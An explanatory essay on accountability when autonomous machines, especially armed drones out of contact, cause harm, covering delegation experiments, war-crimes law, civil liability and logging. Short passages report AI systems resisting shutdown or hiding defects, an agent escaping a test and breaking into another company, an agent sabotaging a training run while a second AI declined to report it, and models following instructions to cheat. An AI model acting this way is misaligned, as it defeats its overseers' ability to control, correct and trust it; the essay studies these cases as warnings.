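Nobody punishes an autopilot either, and holding the airline and the manufacturer responsible seems to be enough. DeBardeleben partly agrees with this objection, but replies that an organisation's liability affects an action only if it has led the organisation to put controls in place beforehand. Those controls have to be on board a vehicle when it leaves if it will be out of contact.

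Designers might instead try to give an AI system something to lose, such as its continued operation. DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority, much as some captains conceal their mistakes.

The asymmetry matters more for some machines than for others. Deterrence exists because people are tempted to do something other than their job. A vehicle that follows the Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders has 18 possible runs and can't add another, so the self-interest part of the principal–agent problem hardly applies to it. Hidden action and selection still apply fully, because its owners can't see it and have to test it first.

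Software that searches for its own way to reach a goal may find a route that nobody wanted, even if it has no interests of its own. DeBardeleben cites the AI agent that escaped from an OpenAI test in July 2026 and broke into the company Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions over several days. On his reading, the system kept pursuing its objective after the barriers around it had failed. A human contractor told to solve the same test would probably have stopped at the first break-in, if only because they feared prison.

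### One mistake, many copies

DeBardeleben's remedy is to have at least one other process approve or audit each proposed action. B-59 had a version of this, since Savitsky consulted two officers before he acted. A vehicle could carry a second program to check each proposed attack, preferably written by different engineers and using different sensors.

Requiring several checkers to agree protects against error only if the checkers differ from one another. Suppose each of three officers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing to fire, and the captain will fire only if all three agree. If they judge independently, the chance of a wrongful launch is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Three copies of one program with the same error rate would all make the same mistake on the same data, so the chance would stay at one in ten.

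Real officers fall between these figures, because they have the same training, hear the same rumours and serve in the same hot submarine. Different AI models may also fall between them. DeBardeleben warns that models trained on similar material share many weaknesses. He describes a simulated case from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. A second AI system reviewed the record and didn't report the sabotage, because it shared the objection.

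Drones that run identical software also share its faults, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool every other drone that sees it from a similar angle. A hundred human pilots would be less predictable, but at least a few might notice something was wrong. Drones are easier to correct once engineers find the fault, because one update can fix all those in contact.

### When the instruction is to cheat

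Most comparisons between people and machines mix two questions: whether the machine is better at the task and whether it behaves differently as a delegate. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) separates them. Participants chose whether their own result on a logic task or a delegate's result would decide how much a third person earned. Some had a human delegate and others an algorithm, which the researchers programmed to make mistakes as often as the people in the room did. Participants saw the delegate's record before choosing. Commanders can rarely compare a drone and a scout this fairly, because the two have different strengths.

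In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how delegates respond to dishonest instructions. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for reporting ten die rolls, where higher reported numbers earned more money. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 human agents and to AI language models. In a second task, agents reported income that was taxed at 35 per cent, and the tax went to the Red Cross.

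People and models both overwhelmingly complied with requests for honesty. They differed when instructed to cheat fully, by reporting a six every time in the die-roll task or declaring no income in the tax task. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people with those meant for machines.

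Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it. In the die-roll task, a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness had little effect on three of the four models. The most effective warning across the models was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, which the researchers added to the end of the user's instructions. This supports the Naval Postgraduate School's preference for specific constraints over general principles, although a warning, unlike an outside barrier, can't block an action.

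The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Their makers have since replaced all four, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. Newer models aren't necessarily more likely to refuse, since GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and responded best to the warnings.

Köbis and colleagues also found that the form of the instructions changed how honest people were. In an earlier die-roll experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

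| How people gave the report | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who had to spell out the lie were much less willing to tell it. The dial may exaggerate the effect, since profit was one of its ready-made choices, but changing its labels made little difference. A commander who tells a machine to clear a valley by noon may likewise avoid thinking about what will happen to the people in it. That is harder to avoid when the commander has to write down what the machine may do to each kind of person and vehicle. This is a reason to give the machine exact mission orders rather than a general statement of intent, even if it could interpret both.

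When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they gave human and machine agents similar ones. Köbis and colleagues found no clear difference in the die-roll task. In the tax task, people wanted machine agents to declare 82.9 per cent of income on average and human agents 85 per cent. The larger risk came from how the agents responded, because machines were more likely than humans to follow the instructions.

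People sometimes behave better when they delegate to machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation when artificial agents played for people in a game of shared risk. It also cites Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. The effect seems to depend on whether the task rewards cooperation or cheating.

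### From cents to missions

The most anyone could earn from the ten die rolls was 60 cents. Nobody was in danger, the human agents were strangers working online, and refusing an instruction cost them only a small bonus. A soldier who refuses an order may face prison and the anger of her friends, and she has trained for years to obey. But she has also been taught the law of war, and she may be ordered to kill someone, which is much harder to go along with than misreporting a die roll. She could therefore be more or less likely to refuse than the experiment suggests.

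The language models also received a single written instruction. They didn't have to operate a vehicle for ten hours or interpret poor sensor data, and the researchers didn't test what changes when a link fails. The 95 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an armed drone would carry out an unlawful order.

The reason for the gap probably carries over. A human delegate may refuse an order for reasons the principal never mentioned and would have preferred her not to have. A machine can refuse only if its training or constraints lead it to, so its designers and commanders largely decide in advance which orders it will reject. This guards against overreach by the subordinate but not by the commander.

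People and machines also leave different evidence. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* contains the account of the crisis that Arkhipov gave at a conference in Moscow in 1997, 35 years after the event. People can explain their reasons, but they forget, and they may want to protect themselves or their friends. If a vehicle returns, its operators can retrieve its log within minutes. The log will show what the software reported and which action followed, but it may not show why a neural network labelled a trawler as a warship.

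| | Human subordinate | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding purpose | Fills gaps from shared training and ordinary knowledge, sometimes wrongly | Acts on the goals, limits and priorities that people put into a form it can use |
| Refusing unlawful orders | May refuse for reasons nobody wrote down, but often obeys | Refuses what its constraints or training rule out, and may carry out the rest |
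| Predictability | Varies between people and from day to day | High for written branches, much lower for learned software in new conditions |
| Self-interest | Can lead to shirking or false reports, but also makes punishment effective | None in a vehicle with fixed orders, though software that plans its own route to a goal may take harmful shortcuts |
| Fatigue | Heat, fear and lack of sleep impair judgement | Doesn't tire, but batteries run down, sensors fail and position errors grow |
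| Identical errors across copies | People share some errors through training and circumstances | Every copy can make the same error in the same situation |
| Explaining afterwards | Can give reasons, but may forget or lie | Can supply an exact log if it survives, but often no reason for a learned judgement |

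## Who answers for what a machine does out of contact

Even if a vehicle's log records exactly what its software did, people have to answer for any harm the software causes, because punishing software achieves nothing. Who answers depends on what each person knew, decided and could have prevented.

Suppose an operator watching video from an armed drone picks out an enemy supply lorry on a road and orders an attack. Target lock is supposed to keep the drone on that lorry. Jamming cuts the link 20 seconds before impact. The lorry passes behind a barn, an ambulance comes out from the other side, and the software misidentifies it as the lorry. The drone hits the ambulance and kills three people.

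The manufacturer had tested the lock 100 times with targets that went out of sight. In two trials the lock jumped to another vehicle, and the manufacturer reported this in an appendix. The certifier, the official who approved the drone for military service, read the appendix and limited the drone to roads without civilian traffic. The commander knew about the limit but not the reason for it, and relied on that morning's report that the road was clear.

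| | Knew | Decided | Could have prevented the deaths by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | That the lorry was a lawful target | To attack it | Nothing, once the link had failed |
| Commander | The limit, the jamming and the age of the report | To send the drone | Checking the road again, or ordering the drone to break off if it lost sight of its target |
| Certifier | That the lock could jump | To approve the drone with a limit | Insisting on a repair, or explaining the limit |
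| Manufacturer | That the lock could jump, and how to fix it | To sell the drone as it was | Making the drone break off when its target disappeared |
| State | What all its officials knew between them | To buy the drone and use it | Acting through any of those officials |

States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, must determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that other states arguably have the same duty. In this case the review found the problem, but the certifier passed on a rule without explaining the reason for it, so the commander didn't realise how much depended on a report several hours old.

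### Direct criminal liability

To convict someone of personally committing a war crime, prosecutors have to prove a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge. According to *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023), the court's appeal judges interpret this as requiring virtual certainty that the harm will happen. Other rules require less. Additional Protocol I covers "wilful" attacks on civilians, which includes reckless ones according to the ICRC's commentary.

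The operator meant to hit a lorry and had no reason to expect anything else. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) discuss a similar case, in which someone attacks civilians because an AI system has misidentified them. In their view, the issue is whether the attacker made a reasonable mistake of fact. By that test the operator is innocent.

The commander would probably avoid conviction at the ICC too, even after reading the appendix, because a 2 per cent chance is far from virtual certainty. But over 200 launches in which the target went out of sight, the chance of at least one jump would be 98 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The commander could be nearly certain that some drone would attack the wrong vehicle without expecting any particular drone to do so. Since prosecutors usually have to prove a crime in a particular attack, this near-certainty might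 not meet the ICC's standard, but it would be good evidence of recklessness.

The manufacturer's engineers are even further removed from the crime. Spadaro points out that prosecutors would need to prove a developer's state of mind, connect the developer's work to the armed conflict, and show that the work caused the crime. An engineer who wrote the tracking software in peacetime, for any army that might buy it, would be very hard to convict.

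Scharf and Bazzy propose using accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. Their model is the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel who contributed to an attack on a village, aware that the attackers were likely to commit crimes. Accessory liability could apply to an official who supplied drones to a commander known to aim them at ambulances. It fits the hypothetical case badly because an accessory helps with somebody else's crime. The men Katanga helped meant to kill villagers, but nobody in the hypothetical case meant to kill the people in the ambulance.

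### Why command responsibility fits poorly

Command responsibility seems more promising because it doesn't require the commander to have intended anything. Prosecutors have to prove that the commander was the criminals' superior, that he knew or should have known about their crimes, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Spadaro thinks a weapon does not meet the legal test for being a subordinate. The test is whether the superior had effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent crimes, punish them or report them to the authorities. In a 2016 judgment, ICC judges listed signs of such control, including the power to issue orders, to promote and discipline people, and to withdraw forces. Some lawyers reply that a commander can also withdraw an autonomous weapon, or limit where and when it operates. Spadaro answers that commanders can do this with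 every weapon, including rifles, which nobody considers subordinates.

The duty to punish is also a problem, because a commander can't discipline a drone or hand it over to a court. One of the duties that define the relationship could therefore never be carried out.

Command responsibility requires that the subordinate has committed a crime. This is the hardest requirement to meet for a drone, because a crime includes a state of mind and a drone has none. Lawyers who want to extend the doctrine compare the machine to a soldier with an excuse, such as insanity. The soldier may not be guilty, but his commander can still be liable for letting him kill. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptions for particular people, while a machine can never form the intent that the crime requires.

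Even if the operator counts as the subordinate, an honest mistake by the operator is not a crime, so the commander has no crime to answer for. The software's error can therefore protect both the operator and the commander from prosecution.

Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train would become a duty to have the system properly designed and tested, and the duty to discipline would apply to the people behind it. Developers and procurement officers could count as commanders. But their proposal concerns software that recommends targets to people, and it rests partly on the premise that such systems don't make decisions autonomously. That premise doesn't hold for a drone whose software has just switched targets. The ICC's statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy, and treating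 software as a subordinate looks very much like such an extension.

*Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2024) is more favourable. It finds the doctrine's theoretical basis sound and, despite serious concerns about applying it in practice, doesn't rule it out entirely.

The ordinary doctrine still applies between people. Suppose the commander learns about the ambulance and the appendix, and an operator under his command then knowingly keeps attacking lorries in civilian traffic. If the operator has the state of mind required for a war crime, the commander can be liable for failing to stop the attacks. On Spadaro's account, the commander might have to ground the drones until somebody reprograms them.

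### Using it as a model for control

Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine differently in *Command Responsibility* (2021). He starts from the fact that commanders control the operation as a whole, not each pull of a trigger, and have a duty to keep it lawful. He therefore defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to carry out that duty. A weapon would have to be designed so that commanders can understand what it can and can't do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate if it does something unexpected.

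His example is a weapon that targets tanks and is slightly worse than a person at telling them from civilian vehicles. Besides limiting where and when it operates, a commander might set up roadblocks to keep civilians away. Near a town, she might also need a person to supervise the weapon.

Jamming can remove the supervision that an attack needs to be lawful. Miller would let the commander tell the weapon before launch what to do if it is cut off. It may continue if the attack would be lawful without supervision, and otherwise it must stop. If a weapon can't take such an instruction, the commander has to plan as though nobody will be supervising it. This rule makes the ambulance case much clearer, because the commander expected jamming and could have instructed the drone beforehand to break off.

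Miller also thinks his model covers accidents nobody could foresee. He compares them to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. The commander relied reasonably on the bomb's guidance and probably broke no law, but she has to report the accident, have it investigated and act on the result. If she keeps using the bombs without taking these steps, she may be criminally liable. Miller considers an accident truly unforeseeable only the first time it happens.

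This is a good account of what a careful commander should do, and Spadaro agrees with much of it. She rejects command responsibility as a way to convict people for a machine's acts, but values it as a guide to commanders' duties, which include understanding a weapon well enough to know whether they can use it lawfully. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) objects that commanders often lack the expertise to anticipate what autonomous weapons will do, so it is hard to say what they "should have known". The duty to understand a weapon partly answers this objection, because a commander who doesn't understand it has a reason not to launch it.

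It is hard to decide what counts as the first time. After the ambulance, the army knows that the lock can jump when a target passes behind a building. If it next jumps in smoke, or between two vehicles on a bridge, the commander may call that a new and unforeseeable fault. Learned software can have many such weaknesses, and each update may add more. Investigators could describe the fault more broadly, as a lock that jumps whenever it loses sight of the target, but then they need to know why it jumped. Miller accepts that finding out is difficult or impossible with much current AI. He thinks that without an explanation, commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

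His model also depends on someone noticing the accident. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which concerns autonomous cyber operations, warns that a system acting at machine speed may do harm without first alerting its commander. If a drone is out of contact, its commander may not hear about the harm afterwards either.

### Claims against the state, the army and the manufacturer

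The ambulance crew's families may care more about getting an admission and compensation than about a conviction. Seeking these doesn't require finding one person with a guilty mind.

Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, examines theories under which a strike could count as an act of the weapon itself. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that when a military command has fielded an autonomous system, attribution doesn't depend on who or what carried out the action. The attack on the ambulance is therefore the state's act.

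That still isn't enough to make the state liable, because the act must also break a rule. The most obviously relevant rule is the duty to take feasible precautions. Spadaro notes that breaching this duty isn't in itself an international crime but can make the state responsible. Sending the drone down a road that nobody had checked since the morning was probably a breach. It might not have been if someone had checked the road a minute earlier and the ambulance had come out of a hidden track. The families also usually need their own government to bring the claim.

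In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. Judge Learned Hand gave a famous test for reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. A precaution is necessary if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

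*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the drone's fault kills three people once in every 1,000 flights, and a court values that loss at $6 million. The expected loss is $6,000 a flight. If making the drone break off when its target disappears would cost $1,000 a flight, including the value of the attacks this would prevent, omitting that safeguard is negligent.

Product liability can go further because, at least in its strict forms, the claimant has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. The defect may be a bad design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. The drone's lock is arguably a bad design, and the warning is poorly placed in an appendix.

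Military cases rarely get that far. American law bars claims against the government over combat. It also protects manufacturers who built equipment to specifications the government had approved, as long as they warned the government of dangers they knew about. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some passengers sued the US government and companies that had worked on the ship's combat system. An appeals court rejected their claims in 1992. The appendix could therefore give the drone's manufacturer a complete defence, even though it looks inadequate as a warning to commanders.

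### Unforeseen and unforeseeable acts

The Naval Postgraduate School group makes two claims about liability that conflict if taken literally. The first is that liability assumes people could reasonably foresee the result. The second is that anyone who decides to deploy a system capable of lethal action is liable for what it does, "even if unforeseen".

Part of the conflict disappears if *unforeseen* events can include ones that someone could have foreseen. The commander didn't foresee that the lock would jump, but he could have found out by asking why the certifier had imposed the limit. The group can consistently hold him liable for that. The group also says that if an operator's trust in a machine was misplaced, the manufacturer or programmer may be responsible for the flaw, so the commander doesn't have to answer for everything.

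The conflict remains when nobody could have foreseen the act. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander can still be morally blamed because he could choose whether to activate the weapon. This shows that he had some control, but not that he could have foreseen what the weapon would do. A driver also chooses to start her car, but we don't blame her if a well-maintained brake fails without warning.

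Strict liability, which makes people liable without proof of fault, would settle the matter in the group's favour, but it is a bad solution in criminal law. Spadaro objects that it would break the principle that nobody should be punished without guilt, and Scharf and Bazzy add that the ICC's statute requires fault. They also examine a proposal to reach strict liability through "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal that can make members of a group liable for one another's crimes. Even the doctrine's broadest form, which a tribunal in Cambodia refused to apply, covers only crimes that were reasonably foreseeable, so the argument returns to the question of what was foreseeable.

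Strict liability works much better for compensation. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, came down in northern Canada after its controllers lost control of it. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object does on the ground, so Canada didn't need to find out which engineer should have foreseen the failure. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without accepting liability.

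The group's two claims are consistent if the state pays for harm whether or not anyone foresaw it, while courts punish only people who could have foreseen it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would similarly make states rather than individuals responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

Whether this would make anyone more careful depends on how much the state pays for each death. If it pays $6,000 instead of $2 million, the expected cost of the drone's fault falls from $6,000 a flight to $18, and a repair costing $1,000 a flight looks like a waste of money.

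### Naming the responsible party beforehand

Civil regulators have tried to avoid these arguments by deciding who will answer before anything goes wrong. In Britain, the Law Commissions of England and Scotland advised the government to stop grading vehicles by level of autonomy. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) describes their report as classing each vehicle as either autonomous or not. The organisations that supply and maintain the driving system are responsible for an autonomous vehicle, and the driver is responsible for any other.

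The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted this basic division, though much of the detail depends on later regulations. A company must take responsibility for each self-driving vehicle as its "authorised self-driving entity". The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over after a valid request from the car's system. If the car has no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

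California puts most of the burden on the manufacturer. The manufacturer must show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages, and since July 2026 police have been able to give it a notice of noncompliance when they see one of its driverless cars break a traffic law. At sea, the IMO's code for autonomous ships keeps a human master for each ship.

| Rules | Who answers | If the vehicle loses contact |
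|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorised company, or a licensed operator for journeys with nobody in charge | The same company or operator still answers to the regulator |
| California | The manufacturer | Police can still send the manufacturer a notice |
| IMO code | The human master has command, while the owner's liability depends on other law | The master remains in command but may be unable to intervene |

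Britain and California assign responsibility to organisations, which can redesign the software, hire more remote staff and pay large claims, whereas a ship's master can do none of these things. Keeping a master ensures that somebody is in charge, but if the link fails and the ship runs down a fishing boat, the master may attract the most attention even though others could have done more to prevent it.

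In a sense, militaries already name someone to answer for an autonomous weapon. Devitt argues that the weapon must be under the command of a specific, identifiable person, who is accountable for how it behaves even when far from it in place and time. Naming a commander rules out the excuse that nobody was in charge, but it doesn't establish that the commander had enough information or authority to deserve blame. An army would therefore also have to name whoever tested the weapon and whoever accepted the remaining risk.

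### Who has been punished and who has paid

Few public cases involve a machine that killed somebody after losing contact. The nearest military parallel involved a crewed aircraft. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had taken off without a normal briefing or the list of protected sites. On the way, the aircraft's data links failed, so the crew couldn't send video or receive electronic messages, though they could still use the radio. They then mistook the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized.

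The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but prosecuted none of them. Its investigators concluded that the attack wasn't a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. Families received about $6,000 for each person killed. Under the law, we would expect roughly the same outcome for the ambulance, with mistakes at several levels, administrative penalties and small payments without an admission of liability.

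| Incident | Punishment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes* shoots down an airliner, 1988 | None, and the captain later received a medal for his service | The US paid $61.8 million to victims' families in a 1996 settlement |
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona, 2018 | Three years' probation for the safety driver, and no charges against Uber | Uber settled with relatives for an undisclosed sum |
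| US drone strike kills ten civilians in Kabul, 2021 | None | The US offered condolence payments |
| Cruise driverless taxi drags a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's permits, and fines, including a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report | Cruise reportedly paid the victim at least $8 million |

In these cases states made payments but punished almost nobody, while civilian authorities did punish people or companies. The six incidents, counting Kunduz and Cosmos 954, are well known but not a representative sample, and most did not involve a lost link. The sums paid in these cases had little to do with the harm. The payment for each death in Kunduz was a small fraction of what relatives received after the *Vincennes* case.

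The Cruise case also shows that a fallback can cause harm. Another car had knocked the woman into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was the sort of safe response its designers had intended. The criminal fine was for leaving the dragging out of a report to a federal regulator, not for the decision to pull over.

### The moral crumple zone

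Only the Arizona safety driver got a criminal record. She was partly to blame, because she had been watching a television programme on her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor oversight of its drivers. The software had failed to recognise a person crossing the road with a bicycle, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

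The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may absorb the blame, even with very little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the pilots suddenly had to fly manually after their autopilot disconnected.

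Experiments support part of this. In 2024 Mads Arnestad and colleagues reported that people blamed the human more for an AI system's mistake if the system had a manual mode. They did so even when the person had no time or ability to take control, as in some self-driving car crashes. An abort button can therefore make an operator look guilty even when the link it needs has failed. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less.

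These judgements were about short written stories, mostly involving cars, and a court would hear far more evidence. People sometimes blame the machine too. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned 67 per cent of the blame for a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages, and Tesla contested the award.

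The operator in the ambulance case is an obvious target for blame, because the last video will show a person selecting a vehicle and pressing a button, but not the appendix that mattered more. Investigators can protect the operator only if they can prove when the link failed and what happened afterward.

### What an investigation needs

The main requirement in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* is that an enquiry must be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. The paper suggests giving each part of the system an "authorised power", the range of actions that part may take without asking the level above. Investigators could then see whether the tracking software had exceeded its limits or somebody had set them too wide.

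Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want military AI systems to feed a continuous archive of their actions, the sequence of their decisions and their operators' inputs. This works while the drone is connected. For the 20 seconds after the link fails, the drone has to store the record on board, and the explosion that follows may destroy it.

| Record | What it would settle about the ambulance | Where a copy can survive |
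|---|---|---|
| Orders as approved | Whether the commander told the drone to break off if it lost its target | Control station, with a digital signature |
| Software version and settings | Whether the drone had the same fault as in the trials | Control station, before launch |
| Constraint checks | Whether the software noticed that it had lost the lorry | On board, or in short messages |
| Time of contact loss | Whether anyone could still have stopped the attack | Control station and on board |
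| Sensor data | What the software had in view when it switched vehicles | A protected recorder, or another drone |

Scharf and Bazzy warn that if a system has changed since the attack, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time. The army should therefore keep an exact copy of the software each drone was running, so that testers can replay the attack with a lorry, a barn and an ambulance.

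Both the drone and its control station need to record when contact was lost. Suppose jamming blocks the drone's receiver at 10:14:05 but its video keeps arriving until 10:14:11. The operator may have seen the ambulance and pressed the abort button at 10:14:08. The control station's log would show the attempt, and the drone's would show that no command arrived. From the video alone, it could look as though the operator had watched for six seconds and done nothing. The two clocks also have to agree to well within a second.

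A drone can save some of its record by sending the most important parts first. If its constraint checks take up 100 bytes a second, 20 seconds of them come to 2 kilobytes, which a slow link of 10 kilobits a second can carry in 1.6 seconds. Twenty seconds of video at 2 megabits a second would take more than an hour over the same link. During a brief gap in the jamming, the drone might be able to report that its software had lost the lorry and found a vehicle again three seconds later, but not send the video showing the ambulance. To recover that footage, the army would need a recorder that can survive the explosion or a second drone filming from a distance. An undersea vehicle that was about to sink could release a small buoy with a copy of its log, although a navy that had ordered silence might not want it to.

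Someone outside the chain of command also has to be able to read the records. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state can hold all the evidence international law would require to establish its responsibility and disclose none of it at home. An army that won't publish its logs could at least give an independent inspector a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the contents that would be different if anyone altered them. The code would reveal no secrets, but if a court later ordered the army to produce the file, the inspector could check that it was still the original.
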